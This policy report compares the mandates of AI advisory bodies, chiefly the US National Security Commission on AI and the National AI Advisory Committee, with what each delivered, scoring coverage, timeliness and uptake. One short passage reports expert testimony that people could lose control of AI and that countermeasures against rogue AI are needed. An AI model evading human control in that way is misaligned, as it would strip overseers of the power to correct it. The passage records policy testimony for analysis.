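# Do national AI commissions and expert panels deliver what their mandates required?

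## How a mandate can be compared with what a body delivered

An AI advisory body is a group of experts, officials or politicians that a government, parliament or international organisation appoints to study and advise on artificial intelligence. Names for these bodies include commission, council, committee, expert group and panel. Most can make recommendations but not rules. Each works from a mandate, the written instruction that sets out what the body must examine, what it must produce and by when. A mandate may be a statute, a resolution, a charter or terms of reference. The body's sponsor is the government, parliament or organisation that created it and receives its work. Its deliverables are the reports, guidelines or other products that the mandate requires.

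This report examines two bodies that the US Congress provided for by law, the National Security Commission on AI and the National AI Advisory Committee. It also examines the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI; national bodies in Germany, Sweden, Canada and Australia; and the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of states founded. The remaining cases are three United Nations bodies, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the scientific panel on AI and the expert group on autonomous weapons. Comparing each mandate with the published work is mostly clerical, but the result depends on how firmly the mandate bound the body, how its drafters worded it and what counts as fulfilling it.

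### Who issues a mandate, and what it can require

A mandate set by statute is the firmest kind, because changing it takes another law. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, counts more than 170 temporary commissions that the U.S. Congress has set up since 1989. The laws creating them usually assign specific tasks and set a deadline for a final report. Those deadlines have ranged from under six months to three years or more.

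Such a law generally requires nothing beyond the report. The recommendations are advisory, and in most cases Congress need not act on them or even reply. The Congressional Research Service notes exceptions. In five instances, Congress had a commission draw up a list of military bases to close or realign, and the statute set a fast-track procedure for considering the list. This kept members from bargaining over individual bases.

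Congress can also order a cabinet secretary to create the body, as it did with the National AI Advisory Committee. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's members but cannot remove any of its duties, because those are set by law.

A parliamentary resolution is a decision that a chamber makes by vote, without passing a full law. A parliament can use one to give a committee or study commission a list of questions and a deadline for reporting back. The body must then report to parliament. The government did not issue the mandate and generally has no duty to carry out the body's recommendations.

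A mandate set by government decision is quicker to make and looser. A cabinet, a minister or an executive such as the European Commission writes the terms of reference and picks the members. In the United States, presidential and agency commissions typically report only to the president or the agency head. A sponsor that wrote the terms alone can usually change them without anyone else's agreement, or dissolve the body early, so a fair comparison has to use the mandate in force when the body did its work.

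United Nations member states issue mandates through resolutions and decisions. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) describes a mandate as generally a "request or directive for action" addressed to the Secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff) or another implementing entity. An advisory body's recommendations require action by the Secretariat only once the General Assembly or the Economic and Social Council adopts them. A UN panel can therefore complete every task in its resolution without creating any new obligation for the organisation.

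UN mandates are also hard to compare with results because more than 85 per cent of the active ones contain no instructions on review or termination, so nobody has to check at a set time whether the work was done. Resolutions of the three main organs averaged more than 3,000 words in 2024, nearly triple the length of thirty years earlier, and the United Nations warned that more complex texts can obscure priorities. A General Assembly resolution of 31 March 2026 gave a working group until the end of May to draft model clauses on reviewing and retiring mandates, according to IISD's *UNGA Strengthens Mandate Creation, Implementation, and Review* (2026), a news report from a sustainable-development institute.

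The remaining way to set up a body is through an agreement between states, either a legally binding treaty or a non-binding political declaration. Either way, the founding text tends to cover the members' shared aims, the governing structure and who pays. Specific tasks may appear only later, in work plans that the members approve, so the founding mandate may contain very few items against which the body's work could be judged.

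### "Shall report on" and "shall advise, including on"

Two mandates can name the same topic but create different duties. If a law provides that a commission "shall report on" AI and employment, a report with nothing on employment breaches the mandate. If the law instead provides that the commission "shall advise on AI policy, including on employment", readers can disagree about whether it must cover employment. Some will take "including" to introduce examples, from which the commission may choose. Others will answer that "shall" governs the whole sentence, and that the drafters named employment because they wanted advice on it.

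Both kinds of wording occur in the section of the U.S. Code titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Under subsection (d), the committee must advise the President and a White House office on the federal government's AI initiative, "including recommendations related to" thirteen topics, from the country's competitiveness in AI to the balance of funding across the initiative. Subsection (f) is much stricter, requiring the committee to send a report to the President and a long list of congressional committees within one year of 1 January 2021, and at least once every three years after that.

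The firm duty to report depends on the looser duty in (d), though, because subsection (f) requires a report on the committee's "findings and recommendations" under the earlier subsections. A committee that reported on time on five of the thirteen topics would satisfy (f), and a defender of the menu reading could argue that it also satisfied (d). NIST, the federal standards agency, favors the stricter reading on its page about the committee, which describes the list as topics on which the statute "directs NAIAC to provide recommendations". An agency's paraphrase doesn't settle the legal question, but it does show that the stricter reading is a natural one.

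In the next section of the same law, Congress provided for a task force on a national AI research resource and told it "to propose a roadmap detailing how such resource should be established and sustained". The roadmap was a requirement rather than one of several options, so the task force would clearly have failed if it had not published one.

The comparisons below count each separately listed topic or task in a mandate as one item. Topics listed after "including" count too, because the sponsor chose to name them and several mandates would lose most of their content without them. However, omitting a topic listed under "shall report on" is a breach of the mandate, while omitting one listed after "including" is a gap in coverage that the body may be able to justify.

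### The five-part test

Every case faces the same questions:

1. Did the body deliver the product that the mandate required?
2. Did it deliver on time? If the sponsor moved the deadline, the new date counts and the text notes the extension.
3. How many of the mandate items did the published work answer? This share is the body's coverage.
4. Did the work come in the form the sponsor asked for? An assessment describes a state of affairs, a recommendation tells some actor what to do, and a draft text is wording that the sponsor could adopt as it stands.
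5. What did the sponsor or a legislature later do with the work? This is uptake.

Science academies ask much the same thing as the third question when they have their own reports reviewed. The National Academies, which produce many of the expert studies the US government commissions, send each draft to outside reviewers with its Statement of Task, their term for a mandate. Their guidelines require a consensus report to address every part of that statement and stay within its bounds. Reviewers consider whether the evidence is sound and whether the report fully responds to its mandate, "not whether they concur with the findings". The InterAcademy Council, an international body of science academies, has asked its reviewers much the same question: "Are all aspects of the charge fully addressed?"

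An outsider can make the comparison because responsiveness is judged separately from agreement. Someone who thinks a commission's advice on export controls is foolish can still record that the commission gave it. The guidelines also apply to the fourth question, since the National Academies want recommendations aimed at specific actors and within those actors' powers. A sentence that urges "stakeholders" to "consider" a problem barely meets that standard.

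The parallel is limited because the two kinds of mandate are drafted differently. Staff of the National Academies work out the statement of task with the sponsor before the committee exists, and the agreed text "defines and bounds the scope" of the study, so its questions ought to be answerable. A legislature can list thirteen topics without asking anyone whether a part-time committee could get through them, and low coverage may then be due to the list as much as to the committee.

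The UN's own rules also support timeliness and completeness as criteria. The General Assembly's definition of accountability, adopted in 2010, includes achieving results "in a timely and cost-effective manner" and "fully implementing and delivering on all mandates". The Assembly wrote the definition for the Secretariat, so applying it to independent experts goes modestly beyond its intended scope.

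Outsiders have also checked government agencies' work on AI policy item by item. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, built a tracker for the 150 requirements in the Biden administration's executive order on AI. For the order's first stage, the White House counted 21 requirements as completed, but the Stanford team could verify only 19 as fully implemented or substantially advanced. The gap is small, and work that was finished but not made public may explain part of it. It is still a reason to code from the documents and to treat a body's own claim of completion as unverified.

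### The item codes, with an example

Each mandate item receives one of four codes. A fifth code covers topics that the mandate excludes. The right-hand column of the table shows the codes applied to an invented case, a panel on AI in public services. The panel's ministry lists ten topics, asks for recommendations on all of them and draft contract clauses on one, gives the panel twelve months, and excludes military uses.

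| Code | When it applies | The invented panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The body published a finding or recommendation addressing what the sponsor asked | 6 items |
| Mentioned | The item appears in the output without a finding or recommendation | 2 items: energy use, children's data |
| Passed on | The body left the item to another body or to later study | 1 item: legal liability |
| Absent | A search of the published output finds nothing on the item | 1 item: elections |
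| Excluded | The mandate puts the topic out of bounds | Military uses, outside the ten |

Coverage is the number of items answered divided by the number the mandate required, which here is 6 ÷ 10, or 60 per cent. The other four items count as dropped, a category that includes items only mentioned, passed on or absent. Military uses are excluded from the calculation because the ministry did not ask the panel to address them, so any criticism of that omission applies to the ministry.

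Suppose the panel publishes after fourteen months and gives recommendations but no contract clauses, and the ministry adopts three of its proposals a year later. The full result is that the panel delivered two months late, covered 60 per cent of its mandate, partly met the required form and had some uptake. Combining these findings into a single grade would hide the difference between, for example, a late report that answers every question and a punctual one that answers half.

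The percentage depends on how the coder judges and divides the items. A lenient coder who accepted a mere mention as an answer would put the same panel at 80 per cent. A strict one might split one of the six answered items into three questions, of which the panel dealt with only one. The mandate would then have twelve items, of which the panel answered six, or 50 per cent. Real mandates also contain compound items. The workforce topic in the American committee's statute, for example, covers the use of AI for training, the consequences of job displacement, and support for people who face barriers to employment. The rule here is to count what the drafters listed separately and to leave compound items whole, which favours the bodies somewhat. On a ten-item mandate, a single disputed code shifts coverage by ten points, so small differences between bodies mean little.

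### Why uptake stands apart

Whether an advisory body delivered what its mandate required should be measured separately from its influence, meaning whether ministers, legislators or courts took up its work. Influence depends largely on other people. A government can fall the month before a report appears, or eagerly adopt a thin report because it asks for so little. The body is mainly responsible for delivery and the sponsor for uptake, so a measure that combined them could not show which of the two had fallen short.

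Uptake is also harder to measure. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, reviewed the 103 recommendations in the Trump administration's plan of July 2025. It found progress on a majority, with tangible delivery in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports still under way. The government had addressed those recommendations to itself. When the advice comes from an outside panel, it is also hard to tell whether the advice caused the action, since a ministry may have intended to take it all along. Readership figures cannot replace a measure of uptake. Nearly 65 per cent of the UN Secretariat's reports were downloaded fewer than 2,000 times in the year that the United Nations examined, but its review cautioned that downloads alone do not prove a report's usefulness.

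### What the comparison cannot settle

Some mandates are so vague that almost any activity fulfils them. A body required to "promote dialogue" on AI can do so by holding one meeting, so readers learn almost nothing about the body from seeing that item scored as answered. Coverage also gives every item equal weight, although a sponsor may have cared about two topics and added the other eight to satisfy a coalition partner. The codes in the case studies are this report's own reading of the published documents. Neither the bodies nor their sponsors have endorsed the codes, and another careful reader would assign some of them differently.

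This method cannot detect advice given in confidence. Commissions may meet in private, and a member may privately tell a minister what the group could not agree to publish. This matters most for security topics, where a topic's absence from a public report is weak evidence that the commission did not discuss it. "Absent" therefore means only that a search of the published output found nothing.

A commission can cover its full mandate and still have no effect. If it answers every question on its list, on time and in the form requested, it has delivered under the test, even if the legislature that asked never reads the report and uptake is therefore zero.

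## The US National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. It was a temporary, independent body inside the executive branch. The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and the senior members of six congressional committees appointed its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

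The commission's general task was to "consider the methods and means necessary" to advance AI for the country's security and defence needs. Congress listed nine matters for it to consider, lettered (A) to (I), and added a tenth, (J), for anything else the commission thought relevant to the common defence. The commission copied the full list onto its introductory slides (NSCAI, 2020).

Four of the nine matters concern national strength: competitiveness, technological advantage, international competition and cooperation, and research investment. The others are workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards, and how to manage the technology as it evolves. An earlier bill to create the commission, on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, listed data privacy and security as the ninth matter. Congress replaced that item before enactment, so the commission was never required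 to address privacy separately.

### A late start and a new timetable

The law gave the commission 180 days to submit an initial report, which made it due on 9 February 2019. Two days before the deadline, Work (2019) wrote to the President and the chairmen of the two armed services committees to ask for 90 more days. Work cited the breadth of the review and the partial government shutdown, which had delayed the commission's formal start, and expected to deliver the report by 10 May. The commissioners did not hold their first plenary meeting until 11 March.

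The report came out on 31 July 2019, 172 days after the statutory deadline and 82 days after the date in Work's letter. The commission therefore missed its first deadline, which was set by law and which Work's letter could not change.

The initial report was also thin, at four pages. Work told reporters that "there's not a lot of substance in the report", according to C4ISRNET (2019), a defence technology outlet. He said the technology was moving so fast that the commission might have had to change any early recommendations. The statute allowed the commission to leave recommendations out, because it required only those the commission "may have". But it also required findings, and the four pages mostly described how the commission planned to work. In a draft of the text, NSCAI (2019) called it an "update" in response to Congress's request.

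Congress then extended the commission by a year, to October 2021, in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit over the commission's records. The next interim report was due by December 2020 and the final report in March 2021. The change also moved the final report away from the November 2020 election and into the start of a new Congress, which had time to act on it.

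The commission met both new deadlines, publishing the interim report in October 2020 and approving the final report on 1 March 2021. It is harder to judge whether an earlier interim report, from November 2019, was on time, because the original law had called for an annual report that August but lawmakers were already rewriting the timetable. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the 101-page November report set out seven principles, though the commission stressed that it contained no "final recommendations" and no ranked list of investments.

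### The final report against the statutory list

The final report has 16 chapters and, by VentureBeat's count, 756 pages. Most chapters come with a "blueprint for action" that lists steps for named departments. The table shows the statutory list beside the chapter summaries from NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the overview page of the online edition.

| Matter in section 1051 | Main response in the final report | Code |
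|---|---|---|
| (A) US competitiveness, including partnerships and investment | Chapters 9 and 13: a White House body to write a technology strategy; revived domestic chip-making | Answered |
| (B) Means of keeping a technological advantage | Chapters 12 to 14 and 16: stay two generations ahead in microelectronics; protect know-how | Answered |
| (C) International cooperation and competition, including foreign investment | Chapters 9, 14 and 15: work with allies; guard against foreign acquisition of technology | Answered |
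| (D) Investment in basic and advanced research | Chapter 11: more research money and a national AI research infrastructure | Answered |
| (E) Workforce and education incentives | Chapters 6 and 10: digital experts in government; investment in all AI talent pipelines | Answered |
| (F) Risks of military use, including the law of armed conflict, humanitarian law and escalation | Chapter 4: four judgments and five recommendations | Answered |
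| (G) Ethics in security and defence uses | Chapters 7 and 8: testing, accountability, privacy and civil rights | Answered |
| (H) Data standards and incentives to share open training data | Chapter 11, in part: wider access to the resources that AI research needs | Answered, narrowly |
| (I) The evolution of AI and mechanisms for managing it | Chapters 7 and 8: safeguards and oversight | Answered |
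| (J) Any other relevant matter | Chapters 1 and 5, among others: new threats; intelligence work | Not counted |

The commission covered all nine of the items counted, or 100 per cent. Item (J) is not counted because the commission itself decided what belonged there, and including it would not change the percentage. Full coverage was not especially hard to achieve, because most of the items are broad and the commission only had to "consider" them, not make a recommendation on each.

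The coding of item (H), data standards, is the most doubtful. No chapter is devoted to them, and the nearest major proposal, the research infrastructure, is mainly about giving researchers access to resources. A strict coder could record the item as merely mentioned, which would lower coverage to eight out of nine, or 89 per cent.

Item (I) has several parts, and the commission deferred one of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns on privacy, credited the commission with proposing risk assessments for federal AI, an independent auditor and a stronger oversight board. But the commission did not propose legal limits, and instead proposed a task force that would recommend them later. EPIC had urged it to propose binding limits, arguing that it could not "simply kick the can down the road". The item counts as answered because the other safeguards are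 mechanisms for managing AI, but Congress received no proposed limits to vote on.

NSCAI's *Final Report* went beyond the findings and recommendations that Congress had required by including draft legislation and draft executive orders.

### Autonomous weapons, a ban and escalation

EPIC complained in *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019) that the commission's four-page initial report left out humanitarian law and escalation, although Congress had expressly listed both. The commission made up for this in its final report with a full chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

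The commission's main legal judgment was that autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, provided that they are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. It argued that more accurate target recognition could reduce the misidentification that leads to accidental attacks. Commanders would remain responsible for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

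Authorisation in this sense means that once a human has approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the later steps alone. The commission thought that a system operating for a long time in a city might need more frequent approval than one under water or in space. It rejected a blanket rule requiring approval at each step, partly because commanders might then turn to less precise, unguided weapons.

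The commission also judged that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to keep such weapons lawful, and that there was little evidence that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures. The support for these judgments is uneven. For the United States, the commission could point to a published directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. For Russia and China, it relied largely on the lack of any published equivalent, and conceded that their processes are "secret, if they exist at all". It also cited Russia's use of poorly performing ground robots in Syria, which is evidence of risky deployment but reveals little about China.

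The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verification would require foreign inspectors to examine the code inside weapons, which few states would allow. The commission also expected Russia and China to make empty promises, so a treaty would mostly constrain the countries that obeyed it. It remained open to regulating specific types of technology if compliance could be verified.

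The commission weakened its argument from verification by making an exception a few pages later. It wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilising. The two positions are compatible, because the nuclear pledge would restate existing policy and require little of the United States, whereas a weapons ban would require it to give something up. But that means the commission rejected a ban as much because of what the United States would give up as because a ban would be hard to verify.

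The commission addressed escalation more fully than its initial report had suggested it would. It said an unintended conflict could start because systems fail, systems interact in untested ways, or people and machines misread signals. Faster warfare would also leave less time to calm a crisis. Besides the nuclear declaration, the commission recommended talks with Russia and China on crisis stability, and common standards with allies for developing and using the weapons. It also wanted technical work on verifying future arms control agreements and research on preventing proliferation.

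Opponents of autonomous weapons disputed the conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. The Next Web (2021) also reported that critics quickly objected. This item of the mandate counts as answered regardless of which side is right.

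The chapter on the risks of military AI is the only one without an action plan in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*. Its recommendations do name departments and, in one case, a document to amend, the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review. Still, Congress and the departments got less detail on reducing these risks than on adopting military AI.

### How much space each matter received

The statute does not rank the nine matters, so the simplest benchmark is an equal share of the pages for each, or about 11 per cent. The contents list in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) allows a rough comparison. The first fifteen chapters take up about 99 pages, and the chapter on autonomous weapons, one of the nine matters, has nine of them, or about 9 per cent. It is tied with the chapter on technology protection as the longest.

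The chapters on competition, research and technology protection (9 and 11 to 15) take up about 41 pages, a share close to the four-ninths of the list that concerns national strength. Workforce has about 10 pages and ethics about 11. So the emphasis on competition with China largely follows from what Congress asked for. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticised that emphasis.

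The draft has about 20 pages on laying the groundwork for military AI, using it in war and using it for intelligence, but only nine on the risks of AI-enabled weapons. The general task of advancing AI for defence covers those 20 pages, but none of the nine listed matters is specifically about how the armed forces should adopt AI. The imbalance is probably larger in the finished volume, because the blueprints added pages to the adoption chapters and none to the one on weapons.

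### The lawsuit over records and meetings

The commission did most of its early work in private. It held five plenary meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public, and received more than 100 briefings in its first year. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, then sued on 27 September 2019.

The case concerned two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to hand over existing documents on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. The government first argued that the commission was not an agency under FOIA. Judge McFadden rejected that argument in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019), and the government then argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be an advisory committee.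 On 1 June 2020, McFadden ruled that Congress had made the commission subject to both laws. The parties settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The commission released its records in batches from January 2020. The records included working-group papers, emails from commissioners who were technology executives, and correspondence about a footnote criticising the European Union's data protection law. One report on Chinese surveillance described the technology's "draconian" consequences but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The releases also included Work's February 2019 letters, which are the best evidence of how the commission handled its first deadline.

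The commission stated in its final report that it had held five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages under the Freedom of Information Act, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It cited these figures as proof of its commitment to transparency. They are substantial, but the government had fought in court against having to open the meetings and release the records, so the judge deserves much of the credit.

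### Ties to the technology industry

Five of the 15 commissioners were current or former senior figures at four large technology companies: Schmidt and Andrew Moore at Google, Safra Catz at Oracle, Andy Jassy at Amazon and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Press coverage raised these ties as soon as the members were known, including C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*. Catz also led the working group on national security applications, and Moore led the one on research leadership. Their employers were in sectors from which the Pentagon might buy AI.

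When C4ISRNET asked about conflicts of interest, Work replied that the process had been self-policing. He said commissioners declared their companies' interests when relevant, and the leadership sought consensus, preferably unanimity, so that "one person isn't able to tilt the playing field". EPIC's records later showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

Consensus protects against one commissioner promoting one company, but it does much less about an interest that several members share, such as higher federal spending on AI or the absence of binding limits on its use. This weakness doesn't show that anyone abused the safeguard. Congress had asked for ways to increase investment and keep the US lead, so a commission with no industry members might well have recommended more spending too. The mandate does not as easily explain why the commission proposed no such limits,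 because item (I) expressly asked for mechanisms to manage the technology.

### What Congress took up

Lawmakers began taking up the commission's recommendations before its final report existed. In July 2020 Representative Elise Stefanik proposed a package of them as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to an amendment list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020). Stefanik and Representative Jim Langevin had led the effort to create the commission, and MeriTalk reported that they hoped to put more of its proposals into the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The commission thus had allies in the relevant subcommittee, and they could add its proposals to a bill that Congress passes every year.

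The best count of enacted proposals is 19, all in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Tara Rigler, formerly the commission's spokesperson, gave this figure in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. It is best treated as the commission's own estimate, since the commission had an interest in a high number. The act predates the final report, so the figure measures uptake of the interim recommendations. The measures included money for non-defence AI research and training for human resources staff in recruiting AI specialists.

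The commission spent its last six months lobbying for more of its proposals to become law. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said that commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Later acts are harder to credit to the commission. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, including one for a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials on the future of AI, but by then lawmakers had many other sources of advice.

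### The goal of an AI-ready military by 2025

The commission set a target, which can now be checked, of having "the foundations for widespread integration of AI" in place across the Department of Defense by 2025. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, being "AI-ready" meant that troops would have basic digital literacy and access to the necessary software and digital infrastructure. The commission set no numerical thresholds for these terms, so any assessment involves some judgement.

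Evidence from 2025 suggests the department made progress but missed the target. The Space Force published an action plan for data and AI that March. *2025 in Review* (2025), a survey on Military.com, described this as a more formal approach than the other services had taken. Because the Space Force was still publishing its roadmap in the target year, it had probably not finished the foundations. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-107*, senators heard that the department "must rapidly harness" AI to keep up with adversaries in cyberspace. In December, McSpadden (2025), a retired Air Force intelligence officer, accepted that the Pentagon understood AI's importance but questioned the pace of adoption.

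Data and organisation remained problems. Stiles's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* described the department's datasets as "vast but fragmented", which fell short of the kind of foundation the commission had wanted. The Pentagon also moved its chief AI office out of the top leadership and into its research arm, which officials defended as part of a uniform push to put AI first. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* described adoption at scale as still the "critical next step".

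The Pentagon has since widened its access to commercial technology. In May 2026 it announced partnerships with several companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune (2026). Such agreements can bring in capable models quickly, but they don't by themselves connect the department's data or train its personnel.

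## The US National AI Advisory Committee

While the defence commission was temporary and concerned with security, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a standing body that covers AI policy more broadly. Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act mainly created the National AI Initiative, a programme to coordinate AI research, training and standards across federal agencies, and a White House office to run it. NAIAC advises the President and that office. Its members are experts who serve three-year terms, and those from outside government receive travel expenses but no pay.

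NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists the committee's first members. They included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Anthropic, along with academics, a trade unionist and the heads of several nonprofits. One member, Yll Bajraktari, had been executive director of the defence commission.

### A deadline that passed before the first meeting

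The committee's first report was due to the President and ten congressional committees by 1 January 2022. Commerce did not set the committee up until September 2021, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site, and the members first met on 4 May 2022, four months after the deadline. The report is dated May 2023, and the public announcement followed on 22 June, as Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) recounts. It was almost 18 months late. Commerce, as the sponsor, bears most of the blame because the members started work after the deadline. They then took about a year, which is as long as Congress had allowed for both recruiting the committee and writing the report.

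The year-one report, NAIAC (2023), took the form Congress requested. It sets out 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, most of them addressed to a named agency and some with a dollar amount, such as at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department's civil rights work. The committee took two of its workforce ideas, a digital service academy and a reserve corps of technologists, from the defence commission.

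After that, the committee worked mainly through short memos. NIST's *NAIAC* lists 19 recommendation documents from August 2023 to September 2024. The committee's second annual report, *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), mostly summarises that year's memos and hearings.

In January 2025 the committee prepared a draft report for the incoming Trump administration, with proposals in ten focus areas. NAIAC wrote in the draft that Trump had signed the Initiative Act, although Congress had passed it over his veto, and dated the Act to December 2019, a year too early. The draft is labelled "pre-decisional", and NIST did not include it in the list of published work as of 21 January 2025.

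### The thirteen duties

The table summarizes the 13 duties in the U.S. Code alongside the committee's work. A dash means that none of the committee's listed objectives, findings or recommendations deals with the duty.

| Duty | Year-one report | Memos and year-two report | January 2025 draft | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US competitiveness, including the scale of research investment | Easier immigration for AI talent; an observatory to measure progress | AI for scientific progress | A strategy for funding AI in science | Answered |
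| 2. Progress of the Initiative against its metrics | Missing money has left gaps | – | – | Answered, narrowly |
| 3. State of the science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence | The observatory again | Findings on future risks and safety research | More research on testing AI | Answered, narrowly |
| 4. Workforce | Better labour-market data | Help for older workers, veterans and carers | Support for displaced workers | Answered |
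| 5. Using the Initiative's resources to improve government operations | More money for a federal AI advice centre | Better procurement of AI | Shared testing of AI for agencies; health care | Answered |
| 6. Need to update the Initiative | New posts and councils alongside it | – | – | Mentioned |
| 7. Balance of activities and funding | The observatory would find gaps | – | Another body would set priorities | Passed on |
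| 8. Whether the strategic plan is helping US leadership | – | – | A footnote citing the 2019 plan | Mentioned |
| 9. Management and coordination | A director, more staff and a senior council | A multi-agency rapid response team | The request for staff again | Answered |
| 10. Whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethics, law, safety and society | More research on AI in its social setting | A broad remit for the AI Safety Institute | More money for the institute | Answered |
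| 11. International cooperation | A multilateral research institute | A voice for emerging economies | A global network to build AI skills | Answered |
| 12. Accountability and legal rights | Stronger civil rights enforcement | A system for reporting harm from AI | Individual control of biometric data | Answered |
| 13. Opportunities for urban, Tribal and rural areas | Local labour data; research computing for Tribal agencies | Findings on Indigenous and other communities | Rural and Native American input on AI in schools | Answered, narrowly |

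The committee answered ten of the 13 duties, or 77 per cent. None of those ten codes depends on the unpublished draft, but the codes for duties 2, 3 and 13 are generous. Stricter coding would record those three duties as merely mentioned and lower coverage to seven of 13, or 54 per cent. Because the list of duties follows the word "including", the three omissions are gaps in coverage rather than breaches of the mandate.

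The committee's strongest work was on the workforce, international cooperation and legal rights. On duty 12, for example, it explained that algorithmic discrimination is hard to prove because investigators often cannot see a company's data or how its system treats people from different groups. The committee asked the government to consider giving civil rights lawyers the power to demand documents before suing, a power the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers already have.

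### Progress toward artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Congress asked about progress toward it in a law passed nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. Three of the committee's documents discuss closely related topics.

In its two-sentence statement *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), NAIAC wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's benefits. This is a view about priorities, which someone could hold whether they expected general AI within five years or thought it impossible.

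NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), based on a public hearing on 3 August, went into more detail. It listed catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, election interference and systems that act unpredictably as they become more capable. It noted only that experts disagree about whether superhuman AI is feasible and when the longer-term risks might arrive, without setting out the competing positions or the evidence for them.

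The committee had received something more specific. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement*, submitted for that hearing, estimated that misuse of AI could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, thought people might lose control of AI in "as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". The statement also proposed responses:

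- Governments should quickly adopt regulation that they can adapt as the technology changes.
- The United States should open talks with China on common principles, then bring in other countries.
- Governments should pay for open research on safety and for classified research on countermeasures against rogue AI. Independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do the classified work.

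The committee included some of this in its findings. It noted the division between open and classified research and called for cooperation beyond traditional US allies, without naming China. It did not include the five-year estimate. One researcher's estimate, with such wide uncertainty, was weak evidence about the pace of progress. But it was relevant to the question Congress had asked, and the committee could have printed it alongside the sceptics' reasons for doubting it.

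NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) followed two expert panels in March 2024 and gives a substantive assessment of one field. The committee reported that safety accounts for about 2 per cent of AI research and that 86 per cent of generative AI evaluations test what a system can do, leaving few that examine how people interact with it or how it affects society. Citing testimony from two panellists, Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, it described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative". It recommended that the new US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, cover both present harms and long-term risks.

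None of the three documents assesses progress toward general AI, and in the January 2025 draft the term appears only in an appendix that reprints the committee's duties. The committee had expertise, since its members included people from several companies building the most advanced systems. It had some reason for caution because researchers don't agree on a definition of general intelligence, but it could still have reported which abilities had improved and how fast. Its year-one report proposed that an observatory do roughly this by tracking advances worldwide and reporting at least every three years.

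Duty 3 is coded as "answered" only because the coding rule keeps compound items whole and the safety findings address the state of the science. If progress toward general AI were a separate item, it would be coded as "mentioned".

### Reviewing the government's own programme

Five of the committee's 13 duties (2, 6, 7, 8 and 9) were to examine the Initiative itself. All three dropped duties are among these five.

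The committee reviewed management most thoroughly. It found that the Initiative Office had, for most of its existence, relied on three full-time-equivalent employees on loan from other agencies, with nine advisers in total. The director's post had been vacant since August 2022. The committee recommended filling it at once, giving the office at least six permanent staff, and creating the post of chief responsible AI officer to coordinate agencies. It also wanted a council of cabinet members, possibly led by the Vice President, to settle technology policy across government.

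The committee reported that Congress had authorised more than $1 billion for the Initiative's agencies in fiscal year 2021 but had not appropriated all of it. The agencies had still produced a framework for managing AI risks, 18 research institutes and a plan for shared research computing. The committee concluded that a lack of resources had left gaps. That is a finding on progress in implementing the Initiative, so duty 2 counts as answered. But Congress had asked for a review against metrics that an interagency committee was supposed to set, and none of the 24 actions concerns those metrics.

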